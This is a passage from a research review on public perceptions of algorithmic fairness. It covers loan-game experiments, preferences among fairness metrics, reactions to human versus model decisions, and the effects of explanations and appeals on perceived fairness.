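These games suggest that a company cannot reliably replace a fairness survey by checking whether customers from every group keep coming back. In the first 2022 experiment, blue players in the unequal version left sooner, making 0.69 fewer applications than players in the equal version. In the 2024 games, inequality had no dependable effect on how often people applied, even though the disfavoured group gave lower fairness ratings in three of the four. In the first of these, players applied an average of 6.23 times in the equal version and 6.58 times in the unequal version. Players in both versions made an average of 4.11 attempts to raise their credit score.

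The payoffs help explain this: an application costs 50 coins and an approval pays 100, so applying is profitable on average if the chance of approval is above 50%, whatever happens to the other group. In the second 2022 experiment, players' own chances never changed, and they stayed about equally long in all three versions. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that disfavoured players had another reason to stay because they could improve their scores, and warn against treating equal engagement across groups as evidence that a model is fair.

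The games had only one bank, and players who left it earned nothing more. A real borrower who feels badly treated may be able to try a competitor. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people will keep using a system they consider unfair, but weak evidence about how long a particular lender's customers would stay.

### Which kind of equality people prefer

Perhaps ratings follow measured disparity so loosely because the researchers chose the wrong metric. If people cared about equal false positive rates, for example, they probably wouldn't react much to a gap in something else. Several studies have tried to find the metric that best matches people's judgments, but their results conflict.

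*Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings* (Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues) reports that lay people's judgments best matched demographic parity, or equal selection rates, in a 2019 experiment by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause. When Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to compare models for bail decisions, the workers tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, though a sizeable minority strongly disagreed.

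In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate three ways a loan officer could divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates: all of it to the applicant with the higher rate, half to each, or shares in proportion to their rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200. People generally rated this split as the fairest or close to it. When the rates were close, at 55% and 50%, they also thought it fairer to split the money equally than to give it all to one applicant.

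The researchers call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it is unrelated to calibration within groups. It applies to two individuals regardless of their groups, so someone could consistently support both this rule and equal selection rates. To that extent, the studies' results differ because participants answered different questions.

The first experiment had 200 participants and didn't mention race or gender. Saxena and colleagues then ran two more with 1,800 participants each, one stating the applicants' race and the other their gender. When the repayment rates were far apart, people rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split, but only if that applicant was Black in the first of these or a woman in the second. The researchers interpret this as support for affirmative action. The finding also complicates the search for the public's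 preferred metric, because the usual metrics measure a gap's size the same way whichever group it favours.

Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found a similar asymmetry when they tested two metrics for rankings. Their 480 participants read about a school district that awarded scholarships to eight students, from $8,000 for the top-ranked student to $1,000 for the last. Participants saw each student's grade and group, the proposed ranking, and the total awarded to each group.

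In one case, the four students with the highest grades all belonged to the same group. Ranking by grade gave that group $26,000 and the other group $10,000, and the ranking scored 1, the worst possible, on both metrics. Participants still tended to see it as fair, and preferred it to rankings that scored better on the metrics but departed from grade order. They also liked a case in which ranking by grade happened to satisfy both metrics. So many participants objected to moving students out of grade order to equalize the result between groups, though they had no objection to an equal result itself.

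Race still affected the ratings. In one set of cases, with six students in one group, two in the other and a wide spread of grades, 92% of participants gave the ranking by grade a positive rating when it favoured Black students, compared with 70% when it favoured White students.

Of the two metrics, NDKL gives more weight to the top places in a ranking, while ARP compares pairs of candidates across the whole list. In the scholarship study, NDKL matched people's ratings better, at least partly because the rankings it scored as fairer tended to stay closer to grade order. In the later study by Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues, ARP matched people's choices better. The 224 participants in that study saw pairs of rankings made up only of yellow and purple bars and picked the fairer one in each pair.

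The second study had no grades, so participants could judge the lists only by the position of each colour. They had also done practice rounds in which the researchers told them which answers were correct according to the metric. The study therefore shows how well people can see what a metric measures after some training, not whether they agree with it. Even after this training, only 21% of participants picked the fairer list by NDKL in one pair of 20-person lists, which scored 0.4 and 0.8 (lower is fairer).

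These results suggest that people rely heavily on the information about merit that a survey gives them. They want decisions to follow grades or repayment rates when they see them, but look for an even mix when they see only colours. A deployer who wants support for a particular metric could probably get it by choosing what to display. We therefore can't infer from the preference studies which metric the public would choose in general, though we may learn what people think about a particular decision given particular facts.

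### When people accept an accuracy gap

As the coin example showed, error rates can differ between groups even when a system treats everyone by the same rule. Tong and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for this. They described a hospital's system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B" and gave the accuracy of two models, each trained on only one race. Respondents then rated three possible final systems from 1 to 7. If the separate models were 95% and 85% accurate, for example, the choices were these:

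- 95% accuracy for both races
- 90% accuracy for both races
- 95% for Race A and 85% for Race B, which preserves the original gap

When the separate models were equally accurate, or the question gave no figures for them, respondents rated the equal systems fairer. When the separate models differed by 10 points, respondents gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the gap. The researchers conclude that participants "judged parity as unfair" when a disparity reflected legitimate differences between groups, and that popular fairness metrics therefore conflict with how people think.

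That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The preserved gap beat equality at the average accuracy by a statistically significant margin. Its lead over equality at the higher accuracy was much less certain, reaching only p < 0.1 in three of the four cases, short of the usual 0.05 threshold. The analysis also used a test meant for two separate groups of people, although the same 85 people rated all three systems. A test that matched each person's ratings might have found stronger or weaker evidence, so the p-values are hard to trust.

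The wording also departs from the infra-marginality argument, which is about base rates, in this case how common cancer is in each group. Tong and colleagues thought base rates would confuse people, so they used the accuracy of the separate models instead. But a model can be less accurate for one race because the hospital has fewer records of those patients, because doctors recorded their symptoms carelessly, or because their cancers are harder to spot. Accepting such a gap is different from accepting unequal error rates caused by the disease being more common in one group.

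It's also strange that anyone would rate 95% and 85% as fairer than 95% for everybody, since the equal system helps Race B without harming Race A. Some respondents may have doubted that a hospital could build it. Tong and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored on the original figures, judging any change against them. If so, the ratings reflect how people react to a number they have just read more than what they think patients deserve.

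The questions that mentioned training data provide better evidence for the researchers' view. Respondents showed no clear preference among the three systems when the race with more data also had the more accurate model. But when that race had the less accurate model, a lack of data couldn't explain the gap, and respondents rated the system that preserved it significantly higher in three of four comparisons. They seem to have considered why the gap existed and tolerated it more when it appeared to result from the task's difficulty.

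These respondents were unusual, however. The researchers recruited them through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded most of the rest for giving inconsistent, hurried or nearly identical answers. Of the 85 who remained, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Cancer patients may not reason in the same way.

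### What the surveys can and can't measure

Narrow samples are common in this field. Of the 39 studies in the review by Starke and colleagues, which covers research up to March 2021, 23 collected data only in the United States, one only in South Korea and one only in China. Eleven concerned criminal justice. Together the studies contain more than 25,000 observations, but these don't help a deployer in a country or industry that none of the studies covered.

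Most of the participants in the experiments above also had little at stake. The Mechanical Turk workers believed that an algorithm had judged them, and the loan-game players could win or lose a few dollars, but everyone else judged imaginary cases that didn't affect them. This removes the effect of outcome favourability, which is why Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues chose a fictional school district. Some scenarios didn't involve an algorithm, since a committee ranked the scholarship students and a loan officer divided the $50,000.

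The rating scales also mix perceived fairness with perceived accuracy. Two of the six statements that Wang and colleagues used were that the process would lead to great hiring decisions and that it would make mistakes. Someone who considered the algorithm accurate but unjust would therefore score somewhere in the middle. Gemalmaz and Yin adapted the same six statements for their loan games, so their results share this weakness.

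People also use agreement scales in different ways. In the first 2022 loan game, the clearest predictor of a player's fairness rating was how far the player agreed with statements about enjoying risk, such as preferring "friends who are exciting and unpredictable". Gemalmaz and Yin treat this as a real link between risk-taking and perceived fairness. It could also mean that some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which is called acquiescence bias. Alkhathlan and colleagues list this bias among their reasons for asking people to choose between two rankings instead. Random assignment protects comparisons between versions from the bias, because people prone to agreeing are equally likely to see either version. When a deployer surveys customers about a single system, the bias can still affect the ratings.

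The experiments' main limitation is that they gave participants information that people affected by real decisions almost never have. Workers had to pass a quiz about the error table, and loan-game players saw a new chart of both groups' results after every application. A rejected borrower sees neither, so the experiments may overstate how closely perceived fairness follows disparity outside the laboratory.

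That signal could be faint. The lender from the start of this report refused 20% of group A and 35% of group B. Suppose that a refusal lowers an applicant's fairness rating by 1.03 points, as a fail did for the Mechanical Turk workers, and that applicants know nothing about anyone else's results. Group B's average rating would then be about 0.16 points lower than group A's on a seven-point scale. If ratings varied as much as they did among the workers, a survey of 1,000 people from each group would miss the difference about a third of the time. Even if the lender did detect it, the survey couldn't show whether the refusals were mistaken, because the difference would be the same if every refused applicant would have defaulted.

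## Why people miss disparities and object to systems without them

A rejected borrower who never sees an error table could, in principle, discover a disparity by comparing her case with other people's, but she would need a great many cases.

### How many cases it takes to see a gap

The lender wrongly refuses 10% of reliable payers in group A and 20% in group B. To tell those rates apart, someone would have to follow a number of reliable payers from each group. Researchers who plan such a comparison usually ask for a 5% significance level, which means that they would wrongly report a gap 5% of the time if the rates were equal. They also ask for 80% power, which means that they would detect a real gap of the stated size 80% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

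n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 10% and 20%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per group. The number rises steeply as the gap narrows, reaching about 3,800 per group for rates of 10% and 12%.

Finding these 200 reliable payers takes 250 applicants from group A and about 286 from group B, given how many in each group repay. Outside the lender's trial, a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so she can't be certain that refusing her was a mistake.

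Asking friends about their decisions doesn't help much. Suppose she knows ten reliable payers in each group, all of whom applied. She will hear of more wrongful refusals in group B about 62% of the time, equal numbers in both groups 21% of the time, and more in group A 16% of the time. Even if she hears of two in group B and one in group A, she has learned almost nothing, because equal error rates often produce the same result. A local newspaper that found 50 reliable payers in each group would still miss the gap about 70% of the time. The hospital patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had no better chance of noticing a disparity that took nearly 50,000 patients' records to measure.

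### Discounting discrimination by algorithms

People may not see a disparity as bias even after it has been measured and published. *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) compared reactions to gender and racial disparities produced by human decisions and by an algorithm's decisions. People were less likely to see bias in the algorithm's decisions. They believed that an algorithm treats everyone equally because it applies its rules regardless of whom it is judging. Members of stigmatised groups reacted in the same way, and the belief made people less willing to act against results that might be discriminatory.

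*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed this to people rarely suspecting an algorithm of being motivated by prejudice. Participants also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

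If outrage is a response to contempt, these participants are right to feel less of it toward a credit model, which has no contempt for anyone. But the 140 reliable payers in group B lose their loans whether a person or a model decides, and the lender chose the model. An employer that replaces a biased recruiter with an equally biased tool may therefore get fewer complaints even though its hiring is no fairer.

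### Picturing AI as White

Some of the confidence people have in algorithms may come from whom they imagine behind them. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) examines whether people assign a race to AI systems that have no face, voice or name. According to *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026), in the first study the researchers asked 459 US adults which racial group they associated with six technologies, including a chatbot and a self-driving car. On average, they chose White for 72% of them. Another 465 adults, who could type any answer, named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White. The association held regardless of the respondents' own race, and the researchers also found it in Japan and India.

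People who pictured AI as White tended to trust its recommendations more. People also gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from White adults or people of unspecified race. The second result is better evidence that race matters because only the description changed, while the link with trust could have other explanations. Asking people what race they pictured AI as also suggested to them that a technology might have one. In a follow-up study that offered a "no race" button, most people who chose a race still chose White, but this shows only which race people name when they name one.

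Neither result is about fairness itself. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* describes a project in which the same two psychologists will look for a link with perceived fairness. Until they report, the most plausible link is that people who trust AI more check its decisions less, and so find fewer disparities. Dolan mentions a 2026 survey in which employees who trusted AI decision-support systems more also said they put less effort into evaluating decisions themselves.

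Studies of AI with a visible race make it hard to claim that people generally trust an AI system more when it seems White. George Washington University's *Black AI Bots Perceived As More Competent and Human* (2023) describes a simulated hotel booking in which consumers judged Black chatbots more competent than White or Asian ones. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, the experiment with AI job interviewers, Black avatars got slightly higher ratings for cognitive trust than White ones, 5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale. According to Scientific American, robotics researchers often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race at all. These findings don't refute the 2026 studies, because people could imagine a faceless system as White and still have no preference for a White face on the screen.

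### The objection to being reduced to numbers

People who believe an algorithm ignores who they are find that reassuring when they are thinking about discrimination, but offensive when they are thinking about whether anyone gave their case proper attention.

Binns and colleagues interviewed people about fictional automated decisions on a loan, a promotion, a car insurance premium, an overbooked flight and a frozen bank account. Participants objected to the indignity of being judged by a machine, and they also worried about arbitrariness and about generalisation, which means judging one person by what similar people have done. Comparing error rates can't resolve that last worry. If a lender brought two groups' false positive rates to 15%, it would still be refusing people because of how other borrowers behaved. Viganò and colleagues made much the same point when they argued that people are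 not coins.

*Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) reports that Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found people considered algorithms that make personnel decisions procedurally unfair because they thought an algorithm couldn't judge a person as a whole. It also cites a 2018 survey by Smith in which 54% of respondents thought a personal finance score would be effective at finding good customers, but only 32% thought it would be fair to the people scored. At least 22% of respondents must therefore have thought the score would be effective without thinking it fair, and better accuracy figures would probably not change their minds.

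*The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) uses the German Internet Panel, whose members come from a random sample, whereas much of this research relies on volunteers from online work sites. In July 2021, panel members rated the fairness of several hypothetical uses of automated decision-making and explained their ratings in their own words. The researchers sorted 3,697 answers into 23 categories under four themes: the human element in decisions, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI, and the properties of AI itself. An audit can examine the data and the system's errors, but no fairness metric measures whether a human took part. The answers show the range of things people have in mind when they rate fairness, but they are weaker evidence of what caused any particular rating, since people often explain a judgment after making it.

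Not everyone objects to algorithms. Szafran and Bach describe a survey by Helberger and colleagues (2020) of 958 Dutch adults, who on the whole expected AI to decide more fairly than a person. They also describe a study by Formosa and colleagues (2022), in which 478 North Americans preferred human decision-makers in every medical scenario they read and found the algorithm dehumanising. The kind of task seems to explain some of the disagreement. According to Morse and colleagues, Lee (2018) found that people trusted a human more than an algorithm for tasks that need human skills, but trusted both equally for mechanical tasks.

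### The same loan assessments from a person and a model

People who prefer a human decision-maker may assume that the human is more accurate. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, ruled this out in an experiment by giving the human and the algorithm the same track record. Each of 179 US crowd workers saw ten loan applicants, one at a time, with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. About half the workers read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest read that a statistical model had. After each prediction, the workers learned whether the applicant had repaid.

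Eight of the ten applicants, four men and four women, had repaid. Everyone saw four wrong predictions of default. These fell on two men and two women in the even version, and on all four women who had repaid in the biased version.

Workers who saw the model rated its predictions less fair, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.33). Assuming roughly normal ratings, a random worker from this group would give a lower rating than a random worker from the other group about 59% of the time. Those who saw the model also found it harder to understand, although both groups had the same information, and they were less willing to let a bank use it.

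Calling the source a "model" rather than an analyst made little difference to the two groups' ratings before the first wrong prediction. After that, the workers forgave the analyst more readily. General dislike of algorithms doesn't explain this very well. It seems more likely that people expect occasional mistakes from an analyst but not from a model.

This fits poorly with the research on discounting, especially since Mok and colleagues report that biased mistakes widened the gap between model and analyst. But their evidence that the gap in fairness ratings widened is weak. In the biased version, the model's rating fell 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's, which was statistically significant, while the difference in the even version was not. That doesn't show that the gap was larger in the biased version. With about 45 workers in each of the four groups, the two differences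 would have to be almost 0.6 standard deviations apart to be significantly different from each other, and they were at most about 0.3 apart.

The studies also measured different attitudes. Someone can think a model has no prejudice, and so feel little outrage, but still think it does a poor job and shouldn't decide who gets a loan. The Toronto workers also watched the mistakes happen, which most people affected by a real system don't. The discounting studies are therefore probably the better guide to how the public will react to a disparity it only reads about.

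The disparity in the biased version was as easy to spot as one can be, because all four wrong predictions among the eight creditworthy applicants fell on women. That would happen by chance only once in 70 times, so eight cases were enough to reveal the disparity, while the lender's gap would take about 400. Some workers noticed, and one called the model sexist. But those who saw the biased analyst rated that analyst no lower than others rated the even-handed one, and one of them wrote, "I think he/she was very fair".

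### AI interviewers with a face

Some people in the loan experiment missed a disparity that existed. *Skin-Deep Bias* describes the reverse case, an experiment with no disparity in outcomes because every participant got the same result. The researchers recruited 228 people in Britain, Germany and the United States and analysed the answers of 215. (News coverage gives the figure as 220.) Each applied for an imaginary customer-support job and answered four questions from a lifelike avatar, which could respond to what they said. The avatar was Black or White and male or female, so it matched the participant on both traits, one or neither. Afterwards, the same avatar rejected the participant in a recorded video, whatever they had said.

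Participants whose interviewer was of a different race agreed more that their ethnicity had affected how the interviewer treated them, with an average of 2.19 on a five-point scale against 1.82. Both averages are below the midpoint, so most people didn't suspect much. The ratings of whether the outcome was fair followed a stranger pattern:

| Avatar's match with the participant | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
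|---|---|
| Race and gender | 2.92 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Neither | 2.90 |

In the table, a full match between person and avatar got the highest rating and a partial match the lowest, although *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (Nordqvist, 2026) opens by reporting that the people most similar to their avatars were more likely to feel unfairly treated. The researchers had not expected this pattern in the ratings, and suggest that mixed signals about identity invite closer scrutiny. It may also be a fluke, because the study ran dozens of statistical tests and both of these results have p-values of about 0.03, which would not survive a strict correction for so many. The finding about race is easier to believe because it fits what people know about discrimination by human interviewers.

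### Why people like a blind algorithm

Employers could try to head off such suspicions by announcing what they do about bias. Morse and colleagues, in a working paper for the Brookings Institution, tested which announcement works best. They asked full-time employees in the United States to imagine finding a job advert with a notice about AI screening. All the notices promised fair recruiting. One version stopped there, and the other three each added a policy:

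- The algorithms are blind to traits such as race, gender and age.
- The algorithms check that Black and White applicants have similar chances of getting an interview.
- The algorithms check that qualified Black and White applicants have similar chances of getting an interview.

Only the notice promising blindness clearly raised ratings. Procedural fairness averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale with that notice and 3.35 with the basic one, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 100 experiments. The other two notices averaged 3.31 and 3.39. The effect of promising blindness was clear among women and non-binary participants but not among men, and the promise did little to increase people's interest in applying.

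The experiment can't show that people dislike policies of equal results, because participants apparently missed the message of the last two notices. Those who read either one were not significantly more likely than readers of the basic notice to say that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes or opportunities. The paper also reports that the notice about qualified applicants made ratings worse than the basic notice did, though its average rating was slightly higher. This is probably because the researchers coded their groups in a way that compares each notice with the average of all four.

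Participants easily understood blindness, but its effects are harder to see. Suppose a lender deletes every applicant's group from its data but keeps their district. In both groups, 10% of borrowers in the north default and 40% in the south do. The lender refuses everyone in the south, so it refuses 200 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of the 1,000 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
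|---|---|---|
| Reliable payers in the north (approved) | 720 | 360 |
| Reliable payers in the south (refused) | 120 | 360 |
| Defaulters in the north (approved) | 80 | 40 |
| Defaulters in the south (refused) | 80 | 240 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 14% |

The system isn't given anyone's group and treats neighbours identically, yet it wrongly refuses half of group B's reliable payers and only a seventh of group A's. District acts as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about group, the variable the lender removed. Szafran and Bach point out that COMPAS, which scores defendants, doesn't use race either, yet its error rates differed widely between Black and White defendants.

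If the lender takes blindness so far that it never records anyone's group, it can't draw up this table and won't find out how its rule affects each group. The notice that reassured people most in the Brookings study could therefore describe a company that doesn't know whether its algorithm makes more mistakes about women.

### Judging from the cues available

Fairness heuristic theory (Lind, 2001), which predates the research on algorithms, offers a psychological explanation for both halves of this pattern. People who depend on an authority can rarely check everything it does, so they form a quick impression of its fairness from whatever they can see. They then use that impression as a shortcut for deciding whether to accept its decisions. In earlier experiments by van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, people who didn't know what others had received judged their own outcome largely by how fair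 the procedure seemed, and loan applicants nearly always lack that same information.

Lindermayr and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They propose that people compare a system with their own mental picture of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong, and that people with little time or interest rely more on surface cues. They have not yet tested this.

The theory fits the experimental results. Calling the assessor a model, changing the interviewer's face and promising a blind assessment all changed people's judgments, though none of them changed the decisions. A prompt, polite refusal gives an applicant no cue that false positive rates differ between groups, so she has no reason to suspect it. Even an explanation of the decision acts partly as a cue, in addition to any information it gives her.

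The theory is less useful for prediction, because it doesn't specify how people will interpret a cue. Participants in the discounting studies assumed an algorithm was impartial, while the Toronto workers judged a statistical model more harshly than an analyst who made the same mistakes. A deployer still has to ask its own customers to find out which interpretation they will adopt.

### Mistaken perceptions and different questions

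Perceived unfairness is not always an error. One way to sort the cases is to ask whether seeing the complete audit would change the person's mind.

Some perceptions of fairness rest on factual mistakes. Someone who thinks that a blind algorithm must make equally many mistakes about each group is wrong about the arithmetic, and the district table should persuade her. Someone who assumes that a system can't discriminate because it has no prejudices is also wrong. The participants in *Skin-Deep Bias* who thought their ethnicity had counted against them had reason to suspect it on the evidence they had, but they were mistaken, because the researchers had settled the result before the interview began.

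Some people also object to being reduced to numbers. An applicant who thinks a person should have read her application can accept every figure in the audit and still object, because she never claimed that the error rates were unequal. The deployer can disagree with her about what applicants are owed, but better statistics can't prove her wrong.

Many complaints combine a factual mistake with a value judgment. A person may prefer a system that ignores race because she thinks it equalises errors, which is false, or because she thinks nobody should have to disclose their race to get a loan, which error rates can't refute. Her survey rating would be the same either way, so the deployer has to ask for reasons as well as ratings.

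The rejected interviewees show why the deployer should listen to people even when the metrics show no disparity. The selection rate was zero for every group, but one participant was surprised by the rejection because the interviewer had praised their answers. That participant had noticed a real problem, since the decision had nothing to do with what anyone said.

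## How explanations change perceived fairness

With an honest explanation, the rejected interviewees would have learned that nothing they said affected the result. Many researchers and policymakers hope that explanations will expose unfairness in real systems too, and so make decisions fairer. For that to work, three things have to happen:

1. Someone reads the explanation and judges from it whether the system is fair.
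2. The judgment changes what they do. A loan officer who thinks the system is unfair overrides it, and an applicant who thinks so appeals.
3. The overrides and appeals fall mainly on decisions that were wrong.

Overriding a system that seems unfair can increase errors if the person can't tell which of its decisions are wrong. Our lender's system flags 350 people in group B, of whom 210 will default and 140 would repay. Suppose an explanation convinces a loan officer that the system is unfair to group B, so she approves 50 of the flagged applicants without being able to tell who would repay. On average, she approves 20 who would repay and 30 who will default. Group B's false positive rate falls from 20% to about 17%, which looks better in an audit, but the number of wrong decisions rises by 10.

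### Professors, teachers and highlighted words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, followed this process from the explanation to the final decisions. They recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer each time, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

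- no explanation
- highlighting of task-relevant words that had influenced the system, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten"
- highlighting of gendered words, such as "husband" and "wife", and others that correlate with gender, such as "dance" and "engineering"

The highlights came from two real models, each trained on only one kind of word. The researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so everyone saw the same recommendations. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six fitted a gender stereotype. The system labelled three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors.

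Participants who saw gendered words highlighted thought the system was much less fair, and people who thought it less fair overrode its recommendations more often. Those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary by Gallaga, reports that the override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered highlights than with task-relevant ones. However, the extra overrides were no more likely to correct mistaken recommendations.

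| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants took professors for teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of highlighting helped participants tell the system's wrong recommendations from its right ones. Those who saw gendered words highlighted became more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one, which helped halve the gap in the table. Highlighting task-relevant words made the system look fairer, but participants who saw them accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap widened.

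It is unclear whether the halved gap is a success, because although accuracy did not fall, that depended on which biographies the researchers chose. Three of the six women whom the system labelled teachers were professors, so relabelling a few of them at random would fix as many errors as it introduced. If a system is right 80% of the time, overriding it at random undoes four correct recommendations for every wrong one it fixes.

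The link between fairness ratings and overrides is also less certain than the effect of the highlights. Participants rated fairness after finishing the task, so some may have judged the system unfair because they had overridden it so often. One of the three items they rated was whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words, which builds part of the difference in ratings into the scale. Because participants without an explanation didn't rate fairness, the study can't show whether either explanation raised or lowered ratings compared with giving none.

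### When an explanation reveals bias

Gendered highlights are hard to miss. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether people notice bias through several kinds of explanation. Their 160 Mechanical Turk workers each judged predictions about whether six defendants would reoffend, from models that the researchers had trained on COMPAS data. One model counted being Black against a defendant. The researchers trained the other on data they had adjusted to remove nearly all of that effect. Each worker saw one of four styles of explanation:

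- how much weight the model gave each factor
- what share of past defendants with each characteristic had the predicted outcome
- which changes to this defendant's details would have reversed the prediction
- how many similar past defendants had the predicted outcome

Workers rated the adjusted model fairer on average, and gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed with the defendant's race. This second difference was clearer with the two explanation styles that dealt with the individual case than with the two that described the model in general. In the bluntest example, workers read that if a defendant called Nolan had been White, the model would have predicted that he would not reoffend.

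But a third of the workers thought it was fair to use race in such predictions, or had no view either way, and they didn't rate the biased model any less fair. Readers can learn from an explanation that race mattered, but they judge whether that is fair by their own standards. The what-would-change style was especially effective, but this result became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these prior views, so it needs replication.

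The experiment also made bias easier to find than it would be in practice. Only 23 of about 1,000 defendants had predictions that depended on race, but a third of the cases each worker saw came from those 23. If a court gave every defendant this style of explanation, about 98% of the explanations would not mention race.

Many biased systems don't use race or gender. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared a lending model that used gender with one that used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some applicants had attended women's colleges. The 350 participants saw the model's prediction for each of ten applicants, then predicted whether that applicant would repay on time. The model's predictions favoured three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much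 each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

The charts helped participants notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, participants who saw charts approved fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Written comments from those who saw charts suggest that the charts gave them a justification for agreeing with the model. When a chart showed a women's college counting against an applicant, participants wrote things like "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

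After the first ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants also learned which colleges women mostly attended. Among participants who had charts of the university model, these disclosures lowered fairness ratings and made approvals more equal. But participants with both charts and disclosures made no more equal decisions than participants with neither, so the disclosures mostly undid the harm the charts had caused.

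"Equal" here means equal approval rates for women and men, which is a debatable standard. The applicants' loan records were real, but the researchers made up their genders so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time. The model approved women and men at those same rates. The charts made participants' decisions less equal, but also better at predicting repayment.

Explanations may also raise trust without improving judgment. In two studies of a predictive policing system, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that no type of explanation helped people trust the system only when they should. One type still received higher trust ratings in the first study.

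### Reasons, human checks and appeals

A loan officer can override a system, but an applicant can only complain or appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, looked at what matters from the applicant's side. They gave 267 people a story about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had just refused. The researchers varied three things independently:

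- whether the bank explained how each factor had counted and what would have changed the result
- whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence
- whether Kim could appeal, either by objecting and sending new information or by asking for a fresh decision from a human

Explanations clearly raised ratings of informational fairness, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The chance to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, accounting for 14% by the same measure. The employee's checks had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if the checks made no difference than if they did.

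Procedural fairness also seemed to matter more than informational fairness. A person who rated procedural fairness one point higher tended to rate overall fairness 0.87 points higher, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. These are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, so they don't prove that improving the procedure would do more good than improving the explanation. But they suggest that a bank may improve perceived fairness more by offering an appeal than by writing better refusal letters.

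Participants doubted that Kim had much voice in the process, even when Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal, and at −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal. They knew that Kim could object but didn't know whether objecting would achieve anything.

Human review had a different effect in research on courts. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, this difference disappeared among White and conservative participants, but not among everyone. One likely reason for the conflict with the loan study is that a human decided every case in these experiments, while Kim's bank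 involved an employee only when the algorithm was unsure.

The effect held even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, which should worry deployers. People seem to give credit for the human's presence, whether or not that person catches mistakes.

Explanations also had a large effect in a recent study of AI-assisted rulings by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among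 people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers attribute much of the effect on trust to feelings of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the statistical relationship between explanations and trust. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that explanations increase trust, because the researchers could assign explanations at random but not feelings of respect.

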